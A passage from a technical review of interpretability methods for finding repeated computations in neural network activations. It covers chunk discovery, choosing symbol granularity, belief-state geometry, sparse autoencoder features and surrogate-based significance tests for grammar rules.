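- Their state sequences divided into about as many chunks as the input did. The untrained networks' sequences divided into fewer, which Wu and colleagues interpret as more regularity.
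- Their dictionaries were larger, even without the rarely used chunks.

A network with random weights also produces repeated sequences, because its state still depends on the letters it has just read. A repeated word can therefore produce a repeated sequence of states before training. The number of repeats alone is poor evidence of learning, and in this run the trained network was less regular than the untrained one.

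Wu and colleagues propose that training creates new states to distinguish contexts that call for different predictions. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of AB, where the next letter should be E if AB is on its own and C if it starts ABCD. A network that reads from left to right can't tell these two cases apart until the next letter arrives. It can distinguish both from the AB at the end of CDAB, because CD comes first, so the explanation is plausible for that case.

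The trained networks' dictionaries were also larger than the true vocabulary. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network may have several chunks for the same word, but warn that the extra chunks could come from using too many clusters. The settling after each word could also add chunks. The published comparison can't separate these causes, so the size of the dictionary isn't a reliable count of what the network has learned.

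#### Words made from words

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues varied how deeply the data was nested. The vocabulary began with A, B, C and D, and each round added a new word by joining two existing ones chosen at random. They then built the sequence one item at a time, adding a single E with 80% probability and otherwise a word from this vocabulary. With more rounds, the dictionary of chunks grew, and the sequence of states divided into fewer, longer chunks.

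So the states preserve the nesting in the data well enough for the program to find it. This doesn't show that the network builds long words out of short ones internally. The same merging program would presumably show the same trend if we applied it directly to the letters, because the letters contain longer and longer repeats.

Wu and colleagues also trained networks with 24 and 48 hidden units and found similar regularities. To compare chunks across networks, they switched to unsupervised chunk discovery, which doesn't give each neuron its own digit. One digit per neuron would allow about 3.6 × 10³³ possible names in the 48-unit network.

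### Replacing the hidden state

Wu and colleagues tested whether the states affect the network's predictions by replacing the hidden state during a run, which they call grafting. They started where the network had read E and then A, and was predicting B. Putting in the state for A with the input B changed the prediction to C. The state for B with the input C gave D, and the state for C with the input D gave E.

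These predictions are correct, but the test changed the letter and the state together. The output layer receives the current letter directly, and C always follows B in this data, so the new letter alone could have produced the new prediction.

A second experiment separates the two. Wu and colleagues trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, again among Es, and then continued training on a new word, ABCDLMN. Both networks had learned to expect E after D, but now they had to predict L. Whenever one of them read D, the researchers replaced its state with its average state after reading J and K, when it expects L. This network learned the new word faster than the other, whose performance dropped. The intervention helped when they replaced only the state, but not when they replaced only the input letter.

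This is good evidence that the hidden state carries information the network uses. But the researchers had to know which state leads to L, so the network didn't learn on its own to reuse part of JKLMN. Each graft also replaced only one state, and showing that the network treats a chunk of several states as a unit would require intervening on the sequence.

### Why LLaMA-3-8B needed other methods

Wu and colleagues did not use discrete sequence chunking on LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model from Meta. One reason they give is the computation needed to cluster every neuron separately. They add that language has abstract patterns, such as grammatical categories, as well as repeated words.

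Exact matching would have been an even bigger obstacle than the amount of computation. Each hidden state in this model has 4,096 coordinates, so even if each coordinate's digit independently had a 99.9% chance of matching, the whole name would match less than 2% of the time.

#### Population averaging

Population averaging starts from a known concept, such as the word "cheese". The researchers average the hidden states wherever it occurs and keep only the neurons that stay within a set tolerance of their average at every occurrence. The largest remaining deviation becomes the radius of a ball around the average, and any new state inside the ball counts as a match. They try 40 tolerances and keep the one that best separates the word from other words in the training text.

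They also used averaging to find a sequence in the small network. The input contained ABCD among random Es, Fs and Gs. They averaged the activations during ABCD to make a template of 12 × 4 numbers, then compared it with every stretch of four steps. The number of matches equaled the number of ABCDs. The template allows small deviations, so it avoids the problem of a single changed digit, but someone has to specify beforehand where the pattern occurs.

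In LLaMA-3-8B, each average covered one position. After training on one paragraph about cheesecake, the method detected "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" in another paragraph with few false alarms. Detection worked better in early layers than in late ones, probably because activations in late layers depend more on context. It also worked better for words with specific meanings than for prepositions. Putting the average for "cheese" into the model made it write about cheese, and setting the same neurons to zero could make it avoid the word.

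In their conference slides, Wu and colleagues extend this to a kind of story in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, goes elsewhere to eat it, and reacts. The text describes these four events in sequence, but population averaging represents this kind of story by one typical activation vector, which doesn't show whether the model passed through four corresponding states.

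#### Unsupervised chunk discovery

Unsupervised chunk discovery needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of K vectors by minimizing

L = −(1/M) · Σ maxₖ cos(Dₖ, Xₘ),

where the sum runs over M activation vectors Xₘ, and Dₖ is an entry in the dictionary. Training pulls each activation vector and its most similar entry towards the same direction. The result is much like k-means with cosine distance, and the number of the closest entry can serve as a cluster code.

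Wu and colleagues used Jane Austen's *Emma* to train a 2,000-entry dictionary for each of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 layers. In layer 10, the cosine between a token's vector and its closest entry was typically about 0.5, so the entry's direction accounted for only a quarter of the vector's squared length. The entries matched predictable tokens, such as markers for the start of a text, much more precisely, with cosines near 1.

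Many entries corresponded to parts of speech. Some matched a single category, such as possessive nouns, almost perfectly. The correlations were highest in the early layers. Taking the best of 2,000 entries for each category makes a high correlation easier to find, especially for a rare category. Even so, a string made from these entries would probably repeat wherever the grammar repeats, as with clusters of raw hidden states in other models.

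The results changed little with dictionaries of 500 to 8,000 entries in layers 4, 16 and 30. Larger dictionaries didn't consistently lower the loss, and the correlations with parts of speech stayed similar. The symbol string may still change, because a larger dictionary can split one entry into several without changing either score. Sequences that matched before may then stop matching. A dictionary of 8,000 entries could contain all 500 entries of a smaller one, so its best possible loss can't be higher. The loss didn't reliably fall, which suggests that training made poor use of the extra entries.

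Unsupervised chunk discovery finds states that recur in LLaMA-3-8B, but not repeated sequences of them. The earlier version of the paper lists chunks spanning several tokens as future work. Recording the closest dictionary entry for each token would give the string that a grammar program needs. The model read *Emma* one sentence at a time, so each sentence would need its own separator. Training the dictionaries took about 90 hours of GPU time, while Sequitur could process the string in seconds.

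## Choosing how fine the symbols should be

When Wu and colleagues varied their dictionary for LLaMA-3-8B from 500 to 8,000 entries, their scores hardly changed, so the scores were of little use for choosing a size. Searching for repeats still requires choosing a granularity, meaning how fine the discretization is. Granularity depends on step length, alphabet size and how strict the matching is, and each of these settings discards different information.

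### What each setting discards

A longer step hides brief events and the order of events within the step. Fixed step boundaries also misalign repeated computations. With steps of eight tokens, two occurrences of the same computation start at the same position within a step only about one time in eight. Otherwise, their averages include different neighbouring tokens.

When the signal is a single activation trace, a smaller alphabet discards information about magnitude, because weak and strong activations share a letter. When the symbols are cluster codes, it discards each vector's position within its cluster. If each symbol stands for the strongest feature at a token, the string leaves out the weaker features active there, however many symbols it uses.

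Looser matching discards differences between occurrences of a sequence. Collapsing runs of the same symbol removes information about how long each run lasted. Allowing a mismatch ignores one symbol, which may be the only place where the network did something different.

A researcher looking for phases of reasoning can usually ignore the loss of durations and brief events, but one studying how a network closes a quotation can't.

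### False repeats and missed repeats

The basic trade-off is easiest to see in an idealized string whose symbols are independent and equally likely. With N symbols and an alphabet of size a, the number of pairs of stretches of length L that match by chance is about

N² / (2aᴸ).

In a string of a million symbols, the expected number of pairs of length-8 stretches that match by chance is about 1,160 with an alphabet of 12 symbols and about 0.002 with an alphabet of 64.

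A larger alphabet breaks more true repeats because it adds borders that a vector can cross, which lowers each symbol's chance of staying the same when a sequence recurs. If that chance is 0.9 and independent for each symbol, a true repeat stays whole 43% of the time at length 8 and 12% at length 20.

How fast the error rate rises with the number of symbols, k, depends on the shape of the data. Suppose the values lie evenly along a line and 12 symbols give a 10% error rate. With 64 symbols, the cells are 5.3 times narrower and the error rate rises to about 53%. If the vectors spread evenly over more dimensions, the cells shrink less in each direction, and the error rate rises only to about 23% in two dimensions or 17% in three. If the vectors form well-separated groups, errors should stay rare until k exceeds the number of groups, so a sudden rise in errors as k increases suggests that k has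 passed that number.

The next table assumes a 0.9 chance of survival per symbol with 12 symbols and 0.8 with 64. All stretches have length 8.

| Alphabet size | Mismatches allowed | False pairs | True repeats found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1,160 | 43% |
| 12 | 1 | 103,000 | 81% |
| 64 | 0 | 0.002 | 17% |
| 64 | 1 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 200 | 80% |

Under these assumptions, a fine alphabet with tolerant matching is better than a coarse alphabet with stricter matching. With 64 symbols and two mismatches, the search finds almost as many true repeats as with 12 symbols and one mismatch, and about 500 times fewer false ones. But Sequitur and Re-Pair match exactly, so this option requires the near-miss search that starts from a suffix array.

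Step length has a similar effect. If each token is a step, a computation lasting 40 tokens gives 40 symbols. When each symbol has a 0.9 chance of surviving, all 40 survive only 1.5% of the time. Steps of eight tokens give five symbols, which all survive 59% of the time if the steps line up. But a million tokens then give a string of 125,000 symbols, and with an alphabet of 12, about 31,000 pairs of five-symbol stretches in that string match by chance.

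Real strings will have more false repeats than the formula predicts. If one of 12 symbols makes up half the string and the others share the rest equally, false pairs at length 8 rise from 1,160 to about 15 million. Neighbouring symbols also depend on each other. Lubana and colleagues found that the previous 500 activations can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Surrogate strings give a more realistic count, but the formula is good enough to rule out hopeless settings before running anything.

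### GrammarViz's automatic selection

GrammarViz 3.0 can choose the SAX settings for a recorded series. It works in four steps:

1. The user picks a stretch of the series without anomalies or much noise, and a range for each setting. Typical ranges are 2 to 15 letters, 2 to 50 segments per window, and windows from 10 values up to twice the length of a typical pattern.
2. For each combination, the program induces a grammar with Re-Pair and prunes it to a small set of rules that covers the same steps.
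3. It rejects any combination whose rules cover too little of the series. The threshold is usually between 90% and 100%.
4. From the rest, it chooses the combination with the lowest ratio of pruned rules to all rules.

Finer settings describe the series more accurately and produce more rules, which tends to lower the ratio. If the settings are too fine, words stop recurring and coverage falls below the threshold. The chosen settings should therefore be about as fine as possible while words still recur almost everywhere in the series.

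The smallest grammar doesn't always have the lowest ratio. Suppose one combination gives 200 rules, which pruning reduces to 40, and another gives 50 rules, which pruning reduces to 12. The ratios are 0.20 and 0.24, so the program picks the larger grammar. A third combination with 900 rules, reduced to 90, would have the lowest ratio, 0.10, but the program rejects it if those rules cover only 80% of the series.

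GrammarViz describes the procedure as semi-automated and as working better the more the user participates. The 2018 paper *GrammarViz 3.0* calls it experimental. Windows chosen by hand also vary, from 120 to 750 values across the 14 recordings listed in Ecosyste.ms' *GrammarViz 2.0 public release*, a copy of the program's documentation. The alphabet for these recordings always has three or four letters.

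The coverage threshold is the main obstacle to using this procedure on activations. A normal heartbeat recording consists almost entirely of repeats, but nobody knows what share of a network's activations repeats. Requiring 90% coverage could make the symbols so coarse that repeats cover the string by chance. It would be safer to try several lower thresholds and run the same selection on a shuffled copy of the string. If the shuffled copy gets an equally good ratio, the ratio isn't evidence of repeated computations.

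### Counting the cost of the codebook

A more general principle, minimum description length (MDL), favours the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. *Proper Length Motif Discovery for Time Series Data Using MDL Principle* uses it to choose motif length, which even experts on the data find hard to set by hand.

For activations, the total includes the codebook of centroids, the grammar for the symbol string, and the corrections needed to recover each vector from its centroid. All three are necessary. If the codebook were left out, the best choice would be to give every vector its own centroid, and without the corrections it would be to use one symbol for everything, because a string of identical letters compresses to almost nothing.

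In a layer with 2,048 coordinates stored at 16 bits each, one centroid takes 32,768 bits, so going from 64 centroids to 128 adds about 2.1 million bits to the codebook. It also adds one bit per token to the string before the grammar compresses it. If the corrections follow a Gaussian and the larger codebook reduces their variance by 1%, it saves about 15 bits per token across the 2,048 coordinates. The larger codebook then reduces the total number of bits after about 150,000 tokens.

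With ten million tokens, MDL would therefore keep adding centroids long after the symbols had become too fine for sequences to repeat. Storing the corrections less precisely or measuring them in fewer dimensions reduces their weight, but then the number of centroids depends on that choice. MDL seems more useful for comparing grammars of the same string, where the codebook and corrections stay fixed.

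#### Why good compression can lose the computation

Compression favours symbols that capture variance, but a variable can affect the network's predictions while contributing little variance. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested a case with a known right answer. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction changed at random, every 20 tokens on average, and always to one of its two neighbours. A small transformer trained on this text could learn to track the active direction.

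A linear readout of the network's activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process and 12.5% for random guessing. Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight directions, using only tokens before the first change so that earlier directions couldn't affect the averages. The averages did contain the ring, although their first two principal components did not show it. A circular pattern in the correct order explained 38% of the variance among the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

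Reducing these averages to two components would have lost the ring. Those components came from only eight averages, though, and a PCA of all the activations might well preserve the ring if it kept a hundred components. Even then, k-means would probably not give the planted variable its own clusters, because the variable affected predictions only slightly at each token.

### Predictive closure

Another way to judge symbols is to ask whether each one contains what is needed to predict the next. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call this closure. If xₜ is the full record of activations up to token t and zₜ is a summary of it, the summary is closed when

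I(zₜ₊₁; zₜ, xₜ) ≈ I(zₜ₊₁; zₜ).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula means that once you know the current summary, the full activations barely help you predict the next summary.

They tested this on two models and two collections of text by training small networks to predict each representation's next value from its current one. They scored the predictions by R², the share of variance explained. On GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics solutions, their learned summary scored 0.908, compared with 0.716 for the best alternative, 128 principal components. In the other three combinations of model and text, it scored 0.924 to 0.979, and the best alternatives scored 0.574 to 0.786. Temporal sparse-autoencoder features change more slowly than the principal components but never scored higher, so a representation that changes slowly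 isn't necessarily easier to predict.

These scores apply to continuous summaries of 128 numbers. Replacing each summary with one of 64 cluster codes discards information, so the string could be far from closed even if the summaries are nearly closed.

Closure can be measured directly for symbols by training one classifier to predict the next symbol from the current symbol and another to predict it from the full activation, then comparing their remaining uncertainty on new text. If c and e each follow b half the time, knowing only b leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the activation at b predicts which one comes next with 95% accuracy, about 0.29 bits remain. The gap of 0.71 bits shows that b combines at least two states that tend to be followed by different symbols, so b is a good candidate for splitting.

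Closure alone favours coarse symbols. In the extreme case, an alphabet with one symbol is perfectly closed. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's tests, reducing the summary from 128 numbers to 64 raised R² from 0.908 to 0.948, while increasing it to 512 lowered R² to 0.795. Long runs of the same symbol also make prediction look easy. Always predicting "no change" would be right about 74% of the time for their 64 clusters and 89% for their 12 groups. Collapsing each run to a single symbol before the test removes this advantage.

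### Replacing activations with centroids

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Replacing each of a layer's activation vectors with its cluster's centroid and measuring the rise in loss shows how much the symbols leave out.

Replacing every vector with the overall average gives a scale for the rise in loss. Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 7.0 with the overall average, 4.0 with 64 centroids and 3.9 with 128. Then 64 centroids recover 75% of the lost performance, and 128 recover 77.5%. If the curve flattens like this, the extra centroids probably capture differences that later layers hardly use.

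This test favors more detailed codebooks, so it balances closure well. It is better for comparing codebooks than for accepting or rejecting one. Sixty-four symbols carry at most six bits per token, too few to distinguish even a hundred words, so the loss will rise a lot in any language model, even if the symbols track phases of reasoning well.

The average loss can also hide the effect of dropping a rare computation. If dropping it raises the loss by 1.0 at 1% of tokens, the average rises by only 0.01, so it makes sense to report the loss separately for tokens inside the repeats of interest.

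A centroid may also be unlike any vector the network normally produces, so replacing vectors with centroids can raise the loss even if the symbols contain the right information. To check for this, one can instead replace each vector with a randomly chosen member of its cluster. If the loss barely changes, the members are nearly interchangeable for the rest of the network, which is the assumption behind giving them the same symbol.

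### When the information is continuous

All these methods look for the best partition, but some information in a network may have no natural partition. The clearest evidence comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. To predict such a sequence as well as possible, an observer must track the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

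With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. For a process called Mess3, these points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the triangle, and the mapped activations formed the same fractal. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

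If the triangle is divided into three cells, one around each corner, the beliefs (0.51, 0.49, 0) and (0.99, 0.01, 0) get the same letter, although the first is almost undecided and the second is almost certain. The belief (0.49, 0.51, 0) gets a different letter, despite being nearly identical to the first. Smaller cells group fewer dissimilar beliefs under one letter but separate more nearly identical ones, and no finite alphabet can represent the whole fractal exactly.

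#### When a finite alphabet is enough

RRXOR, another process in the same paper, has only 36 belief states, so 36 symbols could represent them without loss. But the transformer's final layer no longer contained the complete set, which Shai and colleagues recovered by joining the activations of all layers. A string made from the final layer alone would have merged some states, however many symbols it used.

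Symbols chosen to predict the next token can merge states in the same way. Shai and colleagues describe a simple process that repeats 0, 1 and then a random digit. An observer who has seen only 01 knows that the random digit comes next, while one who has seen only 10 can't tell whether the 0 was random or fixed. Both should give 0 and 1 equal odds for the next digit, but they should make different predictions about the one after it. The first observer knows it will be 0. The second should expect a 1 if the next digit is 0, and a random digit if the next digit is 1. If symbols were based only on next-token predictions, the two situations would get the same symbol. A closure test would detect the mistake, because the activation would help to predict the next symbol.

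#### Results from larger models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues found belief states in six ordinary language models that had not been trained on data from hidden Markov models. They gave each language model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, then fitted a linear map from its activations to the belief states. The best layer gave an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and process. When they changed the activations to represent a different belief, the predictions moved towards those that fit that belief. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. They chose processes that are relatively easy to predict and have a distinctive geometry, so the results may not hold for all processes.

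Evidence from natural text is weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose joint activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape can also arise if each feature covers its own region, so Levinson tested whether position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed on at least one set of examples, compared with none of three randomly assembled groups.

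Levinson ran the search with 512 and 768 groups and tested whether the position inside each candidate shape predicts the output better than the nearest corner does. Four of the eight candidates from the 512-group run passed, but only one of the five from the 768-group run did, so even the evidence for continuous geometry depends somewhat on granularity. The test can also check a partition. If a shape passes, replacing the position with a letter for the nearest corner loses information that the network probably uses.

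#### A circle with seven states

The days of the week show how hard it is to tell continuous features from discrete ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that models arrange the days in one circle and the months in another, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations with days and months. It also reports that the circles represent time as continuous, which would make any division of the circle of days into seven symbols somewhat arbitrary.

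Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that interpretation, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Time of day shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

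Seven symbols therefore seem right for the days, at least in the early layers. Near the end of the network, the output changed more smoothly when the researchers moved activations. Seven symbols would not record uncertainty between two days, however. When a sentence was evenly divided between them, the activation moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre of the circle but usually stayed in line with one of the days, so it would still get that day's letter.

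Clustering the raw vectors could easily have missed these seven states. In web text, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim put each day into the same sentence and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. This correction works only for a concept the analyst already knows about, but it shows that discrete states can underlie blurred clusters.

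#### Features that divide a curve

Sparse autoencoders also partition activations. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and studied concepts that vary smoothly, such as temperature, colour and calendar year. Individual features covered overlapping parts of a concept's curve. For years, some features responded to the decade and others to the last digit. This happened even in autoencoders that reconstructed the activations well.

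Even if a network performs the same operation on 1975 and 1992, a string of its strongest features may contain different symbols for the two years. Grouping the features would fix this, but grouping them by direction worked poorly because features that cover different parts of a curve can point in unrelated directions. Such features may also rarely be active together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues got clearer groups from a model that estimates, for each pair of features, how much one's activity raises or lowers the chance of the other's. The model treats either a large increase or a large decrease as a sign that the two features belong together.

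If the position on a curve matters, it is best to use the symbols only to find candidate repeats, then compare the actual coordinates.

### Sweeping the settings

None of these criteria gives a single correct granularity, so the safest approach is to try many settings and see which repeats survive.

1. **Choose a grid.** For example, use steps of 1, 4 and 16 tokens, alphabets of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 clusters, and zero or one mismatch. That gives 30 combinations, or 90 with three random starts of k-means. For SAX, avoid alphabet sizes that are multiples of one another, since they share breakpoints.
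2. **Remove the hopeless settings.** The chance formula, the share of symbols that survive a rerun and the rise in loss with centroids will usually eliminate some.
3. **Find repeats at each remaining setting** and convert every occurrence to a document number and token positions.
4. **Align the repeats by position.** Code numbers don't carry over between runs, but positions do. Suppose one setting finds a repeat at tokens 101 to 120 and 400 to 419, and another finds one at 103 to 120 and 402 to 419. Each pair of occurrences shares 18 of 20 tokens, so they count as the same repeat. A reasonable rule is to require more than half the tokens to overlap in most occurrences.
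5. **Keep the repeats that persist across neighbouring settings,** such as 32, 64 and 128 clusters with the same step length.
6. **Report the whole sweep,** including the settings tried, the number of repeats at each one, and the repeats that did not persist.

Reruns with identical settings show how much persistence to expect. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu reran their clustering this way, agreement with the original clusters was 0.614. It fell to 0.551 and 0.489 when they also retrained the summary from two other random starts. If a repeat disappears as often between identical reruns as between settings, its instability isn't due to granularity.

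Where a repeat appears on the grid can also help explain it. A repeat that appears only with long steps and few symbols may reflect a shared topic or chance, while one that appears only with short steps and many symbols may be a copied phrase. Requiring a repeat to appear everywhere on the grid would be too strict, because a five-token computation can't show up with steps of 16 tokens.

A repeat that persists across many settings is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all the settings use the same activations and their results aren't independent. A phrase that occurs twice in the text, for example, will produce a repeat at almost every setting. Trying many settings also makes it more likely that at least one will produce a false repeat by chance. If each of 90 settings had a 5% chance of producing a convincing false repeat, we would expect four or five false repeats. It is therefore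 best to choose the settings on one set of documents, count the repeats on another, and run the same sweep on the surrogate strings.

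## Testing whether a repeat reflects a shared computation

A rule can recur in a symbol string even if the network never repeated a computation. The repeat may be due to chance, to a phrase that occurs several times in the text, or to the clustering or the sparse autoencoder. It is also possible that the activations do repeat, but later layers don't use what they have in common. Each of these explanations needs its own test. The tests for chance come from research on DNA, turbulence and recorded curves, and nobody appears to have applied them to grammar rules from a network's activations.

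### Chance

A surrogate string is a randomized string that keeps chosen statistics of the real one. If a rule is just as common in the surrogates, those statistics are enough to explain it. The result depends heavily on which statistics the surrogates keep. For example, the substring abcdbe occurs twice in the string abcdbeabcdbe.

| What the surrogates keep | Possible strings | Strings with a repeated six-letter substring |
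|---|---|---|
| The count of each letter | 1,247,400 | 360 |
| The count of each adjacent pair | 3 | 1 |
| The count of each three-letter sequence | 1 | 1 |

Shuffling the letters produces such a repeat only once in 3,465 strings. But if the shuffle preserves the pairs of adjacent letters, only three strings are possible (the original, abeabcdbcdbe and abcdbcdbeabe), so the repeat has a one in three chance. If it preserves the three-letter sequences, only the original string is possible, so there is nothing to compare it with.

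Shuffling is too weak a test for activations because neighbouring symbols in a real string depend on each other. A better default is a first-order Markov chain, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. In a second-order chain, it depends on the last two. New strings can be drawn using probabilities estimated from the real string, but their pair counts vary slightly. Pethel and Hahs (2013), in *Exact test for Markov order*, give an algorithm that keeps the counts exactly. At each step, it counts the valid strings that each possible next symbol would leave and picks a symbol with probability proportional to that count, which makes every valid string equally likely. After ab in the example, c leaves two valid strings and e leaves one, so the algorithm picks c with probability 2/3.

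Higher-order tests need longer strings. With a four-symbol alphabet, Pethel and Hahs's first-order test detected real second-order structure 89% of the time in strings of 50 symbols. The fourth-order test needed 400 symbols to do about as well as the first-order test did with 100. Larger alphabets presumably need much longer strings. The order also limits which rules can be tested. First-order surrogates have the same pairs as the real string, so they can only test rules of three or more symbols, and second-order surrogates can only test rules of four or more.

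All these surrogates assume that the statistics stay the same throughout the string. *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations*, a paper on recorded nerve impulses, warns that simple surrogates make more patterns look "significant", partly for this reason. A mathematics solution, for example, may use different symbols when setting up the problem at the start than when stating the answer at the end. It is safer to make surrogates separately for each document, or for each part of a long one. Runs of the same symbol should be collapsed first, so that the surrogates don't have to reproduce them.

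#### Correcting for the number of rules

Suppose a grammar program finds 500 rules in half of the documents, and we count each rule in the other half. One rule occurs 40 times there. In surrogates of the same documents, it occurs 31 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Its score is

z = (40 − 31)/4 = 2.25.

If the counts follow a bell curve, a single rule would score this high by chance about 1.2% of the time, so we would expect about six such scores among 500 rules. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. Here that is 5% divided by 500, or 0.01%, which requires a z of about 3.7. The rule fails because it would have needed 46 occurrences to reach that z.

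Splitting the documents matters because a grammar program picks out the substrings that happen to recur. In a random string of 30,000 symbols from an alphabet of 12, any given six-symbol sequence should occur 0.01 times on average, but there are nearly three million such sequences, so about 150 of them will occur twice. Each would have a z of about 20 if we tested it on the same string.

Rare sequences can get inflated scores in this way even without a grammar program. In *Coherent-structure dynamics in wall turbulence from state-space trajectories*, Lenz, Elnahhas and Bae (2026) turned simulated turbulence into strings of eight symbols and scored every three-symbol sequence against surrogates with the same pairs. Some sequences scored highly only because they were so rare that their counts hardly varied between surrogates. Lenz and colleagues therefore excluded sequences with a frequency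 of 0.5% or less. Such a threshold would remove most long rules from a grammar, so it is better to calculate the probability of the count directly.

If there are too few documents to split, one can run the whole grammar program on every surrogate and compare the rules found in the real string with those found in the random ones. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (Hanhijärvi, Puolamäki and Garriga, 2009) recommends this approach for data mining in general. It also suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported, when the aim is to choose candidates for further study. This works for a first list of rules, but the stricter correction is better suited to a published claim about one rule.

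#### How many surrogates to make

The Bonferroni correction requires many surrogates. Showing that a count has a probability of 0.01% without assuming a bell curve takes about 10,000, which is also the minimum that Pethel and Hahs recommend. Testing 5,000 rules takes 100,000. *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2023), which is about recurring patterns of connections in networks, lists the need for so many surrogates and the bell-curve assumption among the main weaknesses of such tests.

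Westfall–Young permutation testing, which *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) speeds up for large databases, needs fewer surrogates. It records the most extreme result among all the rules for each surrogate, then sets a single cutoff that 5% of these results exceed. A thousand surrogates are enough to estimate that cutoff reasonably well. The method also accounts for overlapping rules, which tend to have correlated results.

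#### Nested rules

A long rule may be common only because it contains a common short one. *MASA* (2018), a method for labelling noisy time series, accounts for this by treating each accepted short pattern as a single symbol with its own frequency. Suppose a, b, c and d each make up 10% of a string of 100,000 symbols. If they were independent, abcd would occur about 10 times, so 40 occurrences would be four times the expected count. But if bc is already an accepted pattern and starts at 5% of positions, the expected count of abcd rises to 50, and 40 occurrences is fewer than expected.

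#### What these tests remove

Castro and Azevedo, in *Time Series Motifs Statistical Significance*, show how many repeats can fail. They turned 52 collections of time series into eight-letter words with a variant of SAX and tested every word that occurred more than once. To predict a word's count, they used the counts of its first seven letters, its last seven and the six in the middle. For a three-letter word, the same formula gives

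expected count of abc = (count of ab × count of bc)/(count of b).

None of the 65 repeated words in random data passed. In one set of brain recordings, none of 2,767 passed, and in protein data, 29 of 754 did. Castro and Azevedo also found that the bell curve approximated these counts poorly. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, was far more accurate, so it is the better choice for long rules.

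Before testing any single rule, one can check whether the whole grammar is smaller than the grammars of the surrogates. *Communication patterns in a psychotherapy following traumatic brain injury* made this comparison for three therapy sessions written as symbol strings. The grammars did not differ significantly in complexity from those of first-order surrogates. If a string from a network gives the same result, its rules probably reflect little more than which symbol tends to follow which, though a large grammar could still contain a few unusual rules.

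### Repeated text

A rule that passes these tests may still only reflect the input. The simplest check is to run the same grammar program on the tokens and compare where the repeats occur. Repeated tokens are expected to produce similar activations, so repeats across different wordings are more interesting. For this reason, it is best to count a rule's distinct wordings instead of its occurrences. If a rule occurs 40 times and 29 of those are at the phrase "on the other hand", it has at most 12 distinct wordings.

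Phrases with different wording can have the same grammar. "The old house" and "a red car", for example, have the same sequence of parts of speech. Clusters of raw hidden states often follow parts of speech, so one can run the program a third time, on part-of-speech labels.

A special surrogate can test how much the individual tokens explain. Replace the symbol at each token with one drawn at random from the other places where the same token occurs. The new string keeps the text and each token's usual symbols, but loses the effect of context. If a rule is as common in this string as in the real one, the choice of words explains it. (Tokens that occur only once have no other symbol to draw, so this works best on a large collection.)

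#### Features that follow common word sequences

Sparse-autoencoder features have this problem too. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied a public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They fed short token sequences to the model and recorded which features activated. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. At layer 8, 76% of the features could each be activated by a single token.

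They attribute this to the training text, in which some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others, so an autoencoder can reduce its error most by memorizing the common ones. Activations also depend strongly on the last few tokens, even in later layers. When Dooms and Wilhelm gave GPT-2 small only the last three tokens of a text, the activations were usually close to those for the full text.

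Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is a lookup table with one learned vector per token. The autoencoder adds this vector to its reconstruction, so the features only have to supply what the table lacks. In these autoencoders, single tokens strongly activated fewer than 5% of the features. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features from each autoencoder, without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from, on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. For one common design, the average score was 1.7 without the table and 3.0 with it. The sample is small, but an autoencoder with such a table seems a sensible choice for finding repeats that aren't just repeated phrases.

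#### Features that seem to represent reasoning

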